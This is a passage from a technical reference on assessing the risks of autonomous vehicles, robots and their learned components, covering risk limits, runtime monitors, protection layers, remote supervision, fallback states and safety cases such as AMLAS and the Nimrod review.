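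- Below 1 in 1,000,000 for either, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

Suppose 20 people share a factory cell with one autonomous vehicle, all equally exposed, and one collision in 100 is fatal. If there are c collisions a year, each person's annual risk of death is c / (100 × 20). The risk becomes broadly acceptable at one collision in 500 years. Proving that rate would take 1,500 vehicle-years without a collision, or 15 years for a fleet of 100.

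The upper limit is far too high to use as a target. In this example it would allow two collisions a year, which would cause many broken ankles before anyone was killed. HSE notes that even fairly dangerous industries keep the risk of death well below 1 in 1,000. The figures cover only deaths, so an employer has to judge injuries separately.

### Safer than whom?

About 1,600 people die on roads in Great Britain each year, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. That risk would be tolerable under HSE's guidelines, provided nobody could reasonably reduce it. Parliament chose to judge self-driving cars against human drivers rather than against those guidelines.

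The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety is better with them than without them. The Department for Transport began gathering evidence on the detail of the statement in June 2025.

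A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Suppose such driving makes up 10% of miles but causes 40% of injury crashes. The other 90% of miles would then cause 60% of the crashes, so careful drivers would crash at about two-thirds of the average rate. A car 20% safer than average would still crash 20% more often than careful drivers, but one 82% safer than average would easily meet the stricter standard.

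Nobody can do this calculation with real figures, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or distracted. Waymo gives this as the reason it has no crash-rate benchmark for attentive, sober drivers. Instead, it compares its software with a model of such a driver in particular conflicts, as it did after the Santa Monica collision. An authority could use pooled crash rates to judge overall safety and individual conflicts to judge competence.

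Overall road safety also depends on how many miles of driving autonomous cars add. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that total driving in San Francisco has risen, and that Waymo has offered no proof that it is getting people out of their own cars. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the safety benefit.

That reply uses the wrong threshold. If a robotaxi has 18% of the human injury-crash rate, 100 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as 18 human miles. Crashes fall only if those 100 miles replace more than 18 miles of human driving. If most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the train, even a small rise in traffic could mean more injuries. But 18% is a low threshold, and many robotaxi trips probably replace a taxi or a private car, so a net benefit seems likely. A city would need to survey passengers to confirm it.

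### A better average and a worse-off group

A fleet can pass an overall test while making the roads more dangerous for some people. These figures are invented:

| Injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 150 | 60 | −60% |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 15 | −50% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Everyone | 200 | 105 | −48% |

Supporters of the overall test would approve this fleet because it prevents 95 injuries. People are also injured while a safer system is delayed, and a rule that no group may ever be worse off could keep a more dangerous system on the road for years. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than humans would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The fleet's developer could also use data from the cars in service to improve how they handle cyclists later.

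Opponents reply that the cyclists did not agree to the exchange and get little from it. Most of the people spared an injury are in cars, and they do not compensate the ten extra cyclists who are hurt. HSE's limits reflect a similar concern, since they allow a worker ten times the risk of a member of the public. An overall test also gives a company little reason to fix a problem that affects few people, because fixing it barely changes the average.

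The objection is stronger when the company knows about the problem and could fix it. A reasonable rule would require lower risk overall and treat a higher risk to any identifiable group as a defect, with a deadline for fixing it and, if necessary, restrictions on where the cars drive. A regulator applying that rule would have to expect false alarms. If it checked 20 groups whose risk had not changed, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, it would have about a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

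Risks to small groups of road users also take a long time to assess. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Their data could not rule out the 50% increase in the table. Waymo's later figures show nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65, so an increase that large now looks very unlikely for cyclists in those cities. Teoh and colleagues could not make a comparison for people on electric scooters because the police crash data did not identify them.

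## Choosing precautions and testing their independence

An employer who finds a risk too high has to choose precautions, and should start with the most dependable kinds. Schedule 1 of Britain's 1999 Regulations begins with avoiding the risk and ends with giving employees instructions. For the self-driving AGV in its manufacturing cell, the order might look like this:

1. Remove the hazard. If the vehicle always carries parts between the same two machines, a conveyor could replace it.
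2. Separate people from it. The employer could fence off the route and fit a gate switch that stops the vehicle when someone opens the gate.
3. Limit speed and force. Cutting the top speed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second reduces the impact energy ninefold and the braking distance from 1.1 metres to about 12 centimetres. The limit belongs in the motor drives, where the driving software cannot change it.
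4. Add monitors that slow or stop the vehicle when someone is too close or the software behaves oddly.
5. Rely on procedures and supervision, such as training, floor markings and a remote operator.

The order matters even more for a machine with learned components, because a software update doesn't affect a fence but may make a person detector work less well. The update may also change how the vehicle moves, so that staff who have learned to predict its movements now predict them wrongly.

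Employers will often want to start lower down the hierarchy of controls. A company that bought an AGV because its shop floor changes constantly won't want a conveyor, and a warning sign costs far less than a fence. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. The legal test also favours caution, since the company can reject the fence only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

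### Keeping a robot at a distance

A robot can work without a fence if it slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. ISO's 2016 specification, which also set the contact-force limits, gives the minimum distance between person and robot as a sum:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the delay before the robot starts braking, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is how far it moves while braking. C allows for someone reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z covers errors in the measured positions.

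Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot brakes | 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 | 0.20 |
| Person reaches in | Assumed | 0.85 |
| Position errors | Assumed | 0.12 |
| Total | | 2.07 |

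Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed with the same braking force reduces the total only to 1.33 metres. The formula also assumes a walking adult. If a child ran at 3 metres per second, the robot would need another 0.7 metres.

Delay is a particular problem if a learned detector measures the distance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hardware and software used to run neural networks are built for a fast average response, but individual answers can arrive much later. If the detector sometimes takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the arm needs 3.11 metres. The assessor has to use the longest delay and measure it again after an update, even if the new detector is more accurate.

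### A monitor that can overrule the software

Nobody can test a learned controller in every situation, but engineers can put a simpler system in charge of it. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti and colleagues describe three parts:

- The high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally drives the machine. Nobody has to trust it.
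- The safe controller does something simple, such as braking to a halt.
- The monitor decides which of them is in control.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. When an AGV approaches a pallet, the monitor must overrule the network before the gap falls below the stopping distance. For a machine that can tip over or swerve, engineers calculate the "region of attraction", the set of conditions from which the safe controller can still steady it.

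Engineers can calculate one cautious region in advance, which makes the monitor fast but prone to intervening needlessly. Recalculating the region as the machine moves reduces needless interventions but takes computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes a compromise that does most of the computation beforehand. In its reported runs, a vehicle stayed within one metre of its path, and the safe controller took over about once a run, for no more than about a second. Tests on real hardware needed extra safety margins because the model left out some of the vehicle's dynamics.

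A monitor may also need to detect problems before the machine does anything dangerous. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe three kinds of "guard" in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. An environment guard checks whether conditions match those the system was trained for; a light sensor, for example, could keep a drone from flying in the dark. A health guard checks for signs that the network is performing poorly, such as an output that changes when the image changes slightly. A behaviour guard checks that outputs stay within set limits.

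One guard cannot replace another. For example, a network can give a steady but wrong answer about an object it has never encountered, and the health guard would not flag it. Some guards use the network's own confidence score, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that engineers must reset the alarm threshold for these guards whenever the model changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends setting such thresholds from failures found in testing.

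### What needless stops cost

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the cost of a cautious monitor in a driving simulator. Their monitor used lidar and simple geometry to look for obstacles, and it could brake the car to a halt. They made the learned driver ignore an obstacle, placed either in the car's lane or in the next one, and ran each test ten times:

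| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Runs completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a monitor that also knows the lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for obstacles that posed no danger. Adding lane information to the monitor removed most of these stops, although completed trips still took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. In a separate simulator, the monitor reported the obstacle to the planning software before overriding it, and the car got around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

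Needless stops are also a safety problem. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, and factory staff who reset a vehicle ten times a shift may stop checking why it halted. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that intervene too readily among the ways a monitored system can become unsafe.

Giving the monitor more information can weaken its independence. Bansal and colleagues don't let it use any data that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both. They allow lane data because lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection. But in their test the lane and obstacle outputs came from the same neural network and the same sensors, so low sun could plausibly degrade both.

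Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, and half of lane errors mislead the monitor that uses lane data. When the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the formula from Bansal and colleagues gives a crash probability of 91% with no monitor, 10% with the basic monitor and about 50% with the monitor that uses lane data. They call the extra risk marginal, but it is large with these invented figures.

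The monitor's guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, so it would not cover a child running into the road. To be covered, an obstacle x metres away must also be at least kx + b metres high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2, the monitor is sure to detect a child 1.2 metres tall from 50 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, from only 5 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop for a child standing in the road from about 52 mph, but for the person lying down from only about 12 mph.

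### Chambers's protection layers

Most machines have several protection layers, each meant to stop an accident even if the others fail. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident would happen despite all of them. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the triggering event by each layer's chance of failing when needed.

Chambers applied this method to an AGV whose navigation has become unreliable through drift. The starting event happens 0.1 times a year, and four layers could prevent a collision:

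| Layer | Chance of failing | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the anomaly and puts the AGV in a safe state | 0.1 | May fail with the navigation if both learned from similar data |
| Operator overrides the AGV remotely | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and on delays |
| Separate lidar system avoids the collision | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm reduce shared failures |
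| Operator presses a hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | Hardware is independent of the AI software |

The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one collision in a million years. The target is one in 100,000 years, so the design appears ten times safer than it needs to be.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Chambers says assessors cannot assume this, but the worksheet's total does not reflect the concerns in its notes. Only the first row of the table below is Chambers's calculation. The other two are recalculations made for this reference.

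| Assumption | Calculation | Result | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 years | Ten times better |
| The anomaly detector shares the navigation's blind spot | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 years | Only just meets it |
| The two operator layers also count as one | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years | Misses by a factor of ten |

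The emergency stop's wiring may be independent of the software, but an operator who is looking at another screen will use neither the button nor the remote override. If only half of each layer's failures affect both, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.0525, instead of 0.01 if they failed independently. If the anomaly detector also misses the problem, the system has about one collision in 19,000 years, which is still about five times the target rate.

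The operator may also depend on the anomaly detector to raise the alarm. If the detector misses the problem and nobody is watching that vehicle, only the separate lidar system remains, and the estimate becomes one collision in 1,000 years. That system may not be fully independent either, because the AGV's ordinary navigation uses lidar as well as cameras, and steam could affect both systems.

Chambers's second scenario, in which a person unexpectedly enters the AGV's path, has a stricter target of one collision in a million years. The layers are the anomaly detector (0.1), safety laser scanners (0.01), the separate lidar system (0.01) and a fence (0.1), and the worksheet's total is one collision in 10 million years. But someone already in the vehicle's path has presumably got past the fence, and if the fence isn't counted, the design only just meets the target. The total is also based on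 one such entry every ten years, which seems low for a busy shop floor. With one entry a week, and the fence still not counted, the result would be one collision in about 1,900 years.

### How to test for shared causes

An assessor can start by listing what each pair of layers shares, such as a sensor, a power supply, a computer, training data, a software release, the weather or a person. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the monitor on one chip but isolate them in software, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side cannot spread to the monitor. If the chip lost power, both would still fail, so the brakes need to engage automatically.

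The assessor then needs to know how often the second layer fails when the first has already failed. An anomaly detector might flag 90% of strange images in a general test but none of those that mislead the navigation system. A better test runs the detector on recorded cases of real navigation errors. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such errors, it would have to catch 29 independent ones in a row.

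Adding copies helps only if the copies fail for different reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, are right about 99.1% of the time by majority vote. But if a kind of object is absent from the training data, all five may miss it. Retraining can also create a shared weakness. If the manufacturer uses the same new footage to improve the navigation and the anomaly detector, each may score better on its own tests while the two become more likely to fail together.

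### How well people supervise machines

The 0.1 for remote override is correct only if an operator notices the problem, understands it and acts in time nine times out of ten. If the AGV is five metres from someone and moving towards them at 1.5 metres per second, the operator has 3.3 seconds to do all three.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. These approached at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away, which gave the participants about three seconds of warning. They rated their awareness as lower and their workload as higher with the drone than with the car. Wearing a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching danger improved their awareness without adding to their workload.

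The ratings were the participants' own, and the experiment did not test whether they could have prevented a collision. The drone could also face danger from 14 positions and the car from only eight, which may explain part of the difference. Each hazard came after about ten seconds of normal travel, so an operator four hours into an uneventful shift would probably do worse.

A supervisor's workload can change suddenly when a colleague takes a break or more machines join the fleet. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes on 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and had to name the colour of one that vanished. Adding two drones between clips barely affected accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. The task is artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone, but the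 results suggest handing over extra machines a few at a time.

*FleetScape* (2026) describes "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots one person can manage. In its simplest form, it is the time a robot can work alone divided by the time each intervention takes. If a robot works for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is ten. Managing ten robots would keep the operator busy all the time, with no allowance for two needing help at once. Even with five such robots, each needing help about 10% of the time, there is a 34% chance that when one needs help, at least one of the other four does too.

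The number of machines one person supervises varies widely in practice. According to *GURU* (2026), US rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also cites a field study in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car requests advice when it needs it and can reject the answer.

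This ratio works only if the cars request help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars had sent a surge of requests for confirmation at the dark junctions, and the backlog left some cars blocking traffic. The cars all depended on the same small group of people, even though they had no fault in common.

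Adding a supervisor as a precaution can also make a machine less safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

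Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often this happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Their average one-way network delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Markey is campaigning for federal rules, but the delay figures come from the companies' own replies. An assessor who wants to count remote assistance as a protection layer needs to know how often agents answer, how long they take and how often they are wrong.

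### When the fallback state is the hazard

When a machine can't continue safely, it enters a fallback state, such as a stop at the roadside. This state can itself be unsafe, although assessors often treat it as safe by definition. The best-known example is the Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

Another driver knocked the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, but then pulled over with her trapped underneath. According to Cruise's recall filing the following month, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to move the car out of the traffic lane. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor collision with another car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after a collision like this one.

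Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet might never encounter one. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so a hazard with that frequency would arise in its fleet roughly every 2 to 25 weeks.

By contrast, the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to the kerb. This sequence lets someone find out where the injured person is before the car moves.

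Stopping in the lane is not always the answer, though. On a motorway, another vehicle may hit the stationary car from behind. Almost every fallback state is dangerous in some situation:

| Fallback state | When it is dangerous | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Car pulls over | Someone is under or against it | Stay still after any contact until a person has checked |
| Car stops in its lane | Fast traffic is approaching | Keep enough working steering and braking to reach a shoulder |
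| Arm locks in place | It is pressing someone against a table | Provide a way to move the arm by hand |
| Drone lands at once | A crowd is below | Choose empty landing sites before take-off |
| AGV stops | It blocks a fire exit | Mark areas where it must not stop |

HAZOP and STPA can find these cases if the analyst treats "stop" and "pull over" as commands that could be unsafe. The analyst also has to ask what information the choice of fallback state depends on. Cruise's car chose the wrong fallback state because its software had misclassified the crash, and a system that needs a fallback is particularly likely to have wrong information about its surroundings. If a car can't detect whether someone is underneath it, it should assume that someone is.

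Many companies told Markey's office that their cars pull over or otherwise reach a safe state if they lose contact with remote agents. That fallback therefore has to work without the agents, including on a road with nowhere to pull over.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

The emergency stop on a robot arm usually works whatever the software does, because it cuts power to the motors and the brakes hold the arm still. But a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so pressing its emergency stop while it is standing may make it fall on the person the stop is meant to protect.

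A robot that is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 65 kg, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, has about 570 joules of potential energy when standing. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but its weight alone could badly injure a child. It could hit anyone within about 1.7 metres, or further away if it is walking or carrying something.

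IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 stops it but leaves the power on. ISO 10218 requires an industrial robot's emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. It also requires a way to move the robot's joints without drive power, so that rescuers can free a trapped person.

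Category 1 suits a legged robot best, because the robot can sit or kneel before it loses power. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot has a stop command that works this way. But if a humanoid takes two seconds to kneel, someone walking towards it covers 3.2 metres in that time, which the separation distance has to include. Kneeling also depends on the balance controller, which may be a learned component and may be the part that has failed, whereas an ordinary emergency stop works without the software it is stopping.

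In 2025 ISO began developing ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that have to keep moving or adjusting to stay upright, such as legged robots and those that balance on wheels. A study group at the engineering association IEEE also examined humanoids that year and found that the main gaps in existing standards included stability, how to classify these robots, and how they should interact with people.

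Until there is a settled standard, an employer can't assume that a humanoid is safe because it meets the requirements for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The dependable precautions are the ones at the top of the list. The employer can use a wheeled robot that stays upright without power, if one can do the job, or keep people out of the area where a legged robot could fall.

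## Recording the assessment

The short record that HSE asks for is enough for a forklift because the reader knows what a forklift does. A one-line record for a self-driving vehicle might read "Vehicle hits picker in aisle: person detector and scanner fitted, speed limited". A year later, a reader might not be able to tell which detector the assessor meant. By then, the manufacturer may have replaced the software several times, and the employer may have moved the shelving.

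The record must also give the software version, the training data, the operating conditions and the assumptions behind the numbers, so that a later reader can work out whether each rating still holds.

### A hazard-log entry

This entry is for an invented warehouse vehicle:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | H-07, open, last changed 14 September |
| Hazard | Vehicle drives towards someone crouching at a low shelf |
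| Who could be harmed, and how | Pickers, cleaners and technicians: crushed against the racking |
| Software | Person detector 4.2, driving software 7.1 |
| Training data | 60,000 images from three other warehouses, 900 of them showing people crouching |
| Operating conditions | Aisles 1 to 12, lights on, dry floor, at most 0.5 metres per second |
| Precautions | Low-mounted safety scanner stops the vehicle; motor drives limit its speed |
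| Evidence | Detector missed 4 of 200 crouching people in site tests; manufacturer says the scanner fails once in 1,000 times |
| Assumptions | People crouch in a vehicle's path 200 times a year (staff counted eight cases in two weeks); detector and scanner fail for unrelated reasons |
| Residual risk | Serious injury, about once in 250 years |
| Open doubts | Everyone in the tests wore a high-visibility jacket; nobody has tested the scanner in dust |
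| Next action | Warehouse manager to arrange both tests by 30 October |
| Accepted by | Site director, after comments from pickers and a technician |
| Reopen if | Software, shelving or lighting changes, or a vehicle touches anyone |

The residual risk is 200 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.004 collisions a year. If detector version 4.3 misses 4% of crouching people instead of 2%, a reader can see that 0.02 should become 0.04, which raises the estimate to 0.008 collisions a year, or one in 125 years. The 2% figure for version 4.2 is itself uncertain, because four misses in 200 tests are compatible with a true miss rate of about 4.5%.

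The assumption that the failures are unrelated matters much more, and the one-line record would not show this. If dust makes the scanner miss one in ten of the people the detector has missed, the estimate becomes one collision every two and a half years.

The employer can't complete the training-data row without the manufacturer's help, so it should ask for that information before buying the vehicle.

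### From a log to a safety case

A hazard log deals with hazards one at a time. A safety case connects them to an overall conclusion. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe it as evidence and a defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular context. For the warehouse vehicle, the parts might be:

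- **Claim:** the vehicle, with detector 4.2, is safe enough to work among pickers.
- **Argument:** the team looked for hazards using two methods, reduced each risk to an agreed limit, and has arranged for the precautions to stay in place.
- **Evidence:** the hazard log, test results and maintenance records.
- **Conditions:** the aisles, lighting, floor and speed in the log, plus its assumptions. If someone turns off the lights, the safety case no longer supports the claim.

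Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test. The author has to break it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly, then add a "side claim" to explain why the smaller claims are enough. Here, the author would have to explain why controlling every listed hazard makes the vehicle safe even though the list may be incomplete.

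### AMLAS: from a hazard to an error rate

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs:

1. **Scope.** A car that misses a stop sign could enter a junction at speed. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and allow for how many signs the car meets. They also consider how many camera frames show each sign and how far the car needs to stop. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must report a false sign in less than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
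2. **Machine-learning requirements.** Developers turn these limits into a score they can measure. "Mean average precision" combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** The images must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example uses German images, so the team removes signs that don't appear on British roads. It also adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain.
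4. **Model learning.** The developers train several detectors, record the reasons for their design choices, and select the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** Testers use images that the developers have never had, with extra difficult cases. In an illustrative test, the score falls below 0.90 when fog exceeds 0.5 on the test's scale. The detector passes only if the fog it will normally meet stays below that level.
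6. **Deployment.** The car's computer stores the model's numbers less precisely than the developers' machines do, which can make the detector worse. The team therefore repeats the tests on the car's own hardware and plans how to monitor the detector in use.

A reader can trace the 0.90 back to a collision at a junction and question each step. If 95% is an average across all signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 completely, so the limit has to apply to each sign separately. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate could produce a false sign every ten seconds. The driving software would need to detect the same sign in several frames before it braked.

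The 80-metre requirement depends on the car's speed. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 45 mph. At 60 mph it would need about 133 metres, so raising the car's speed limit would make the requirement wrong even if the detector had not changed.

Data collection is also demanding. The team needs images for every viable combination of conditions, and the example's six features have up to 1,728 combinations.

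*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development and says its manual work may be impractical for systems with many learned components. The sixth stage partly addresses the first criticism because it includes monitoring and applies again to each update. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components trained before deployment, so a component that learns during use would need a different method. Other researchers have used AMLAS for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, but the developers of AMLAS are still evaluating how well it works.

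### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The latest edition appears to be the third, which added examples for lorries in March 2023. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a company builds its safety case during design and maintains it throughout the product's life. Both the company and an independent assessor check that it conforms to the standard.

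UL 4600 lists topics to consider but doesn't prescribe a particular technology. According to the scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and design teams are expected to add to the lists, so a company that covers only the listed topics has not finished.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so it gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. The guidance covers safety requirements, datasets, testing, software tools and periodic re-evaluation of the argument while vehicles are in service. Hazard analysis is outside its scope because companies do that under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

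*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies a gap in this approach. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI, but the older standards don't provide a way to do this for cars that drive themselves with a human on standby. Paterson and colleagues describe the conversion for stop signs, but their method leaves out most of the vehicle-level analysis. Converting an acceptable crash rate into an acceptable detector error rate may therefore be the weakest part of a safety case that follows all this guidance.

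The first edition dates from December 2024, and ISO already lists it for revision, so a safety case should cite the edition it follows. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose second part will contain general requirements.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's recent safety case described it as safe.

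Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

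Haddon-Cave (2017) reported in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the team had failed to close or properly mitigate 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The RAF had outsourced the work to the manufacturers, and few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed.

People who write safety cases for autonomous systems could easily repeat these mistakes. They may assume that a fleet is safe anyway after millions of uneventful miles, or write a warehouse vehicle's safety case without speaking to a picker. Haddon-Cave also warned that large diagrams of an argument can give false comfort, and cited an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York on common traps. One is to claim that the team has dealt with every hazard and refer readers to a hazard log that is less clear-cut. A safety case could claim that the team has dealt with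 H-07, for example, although nobody has tested the scanner in dust.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. Short cases are difficult to write for learned components. AMLAS labels 36 items for a single component, from the system description to the final argument. A short summary with links to the detail would help, provided it includes the unresolved risks.

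### Guarding against a foregone conclusion

The first safeguard is an independent challenge. Haddon-Cave found that auditors tended to check whether a company had followed its process instead of whether the safety case was right. A better challenger would test H-07 in the warehouse by putting a crouching dummy in a dark jacket in the aisle and checking whether the vehicle stopped. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) likewise proposes a process that looks for ways the system may be unsafe, to counter confirmation bias.

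The team should also record its doubts, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "defeaters" and divide into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, for example that a vehicle hit a crouching picker last month. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, for example that everyone in the tests wore a high-visibility jacket. A reviewer can also write a "counter-case" arguing that the claim is wrong.

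Finally, a safety case should include predictions that could prove it wrong. H-07 implies that the scanner will have to stop the vehicle for a crouching person about four times a year. If that estimate is right, four or more such stops in a single quarter would happen only about once in 50 quarters. The scanner has to log these stops itself.

None of these safeguards is guaranteed to work. A challenger who depends on the company for more work may be lenient, and assessors may list doubts only as a formality.

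### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody seems to have shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, say there is little empirical evidence of their benefits. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, likewise does not yet consider its assurance objectives for autonomous systems "proven through use" (SCSC, 2022).

The most detailed study is *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues. Four engineers spent about three months building an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. They worked from public documents and recorded 105 doubts about whether the system would work.

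CERN's experts dismissed only one of the doubts as irrelevant. Ten were relevant and not covered in detail by the public documents. The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the engineers had missed or wrongly dismissed.

The study shows that skilled people can use a safety case to find sensible questions, but not that those questions were new to CERN, since the engineers had no access to most of its internal records. Viger and colleagues studied one system that was already running, did not compare their approach with FMEA or another method, and had no data on accidents. Three of the four engineers worked for a company that specialises in safety cases. The work cost very little compared with the collider, but three months of work by four engineers could cost more than a warehouse vehicle.

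### What outsiders can check

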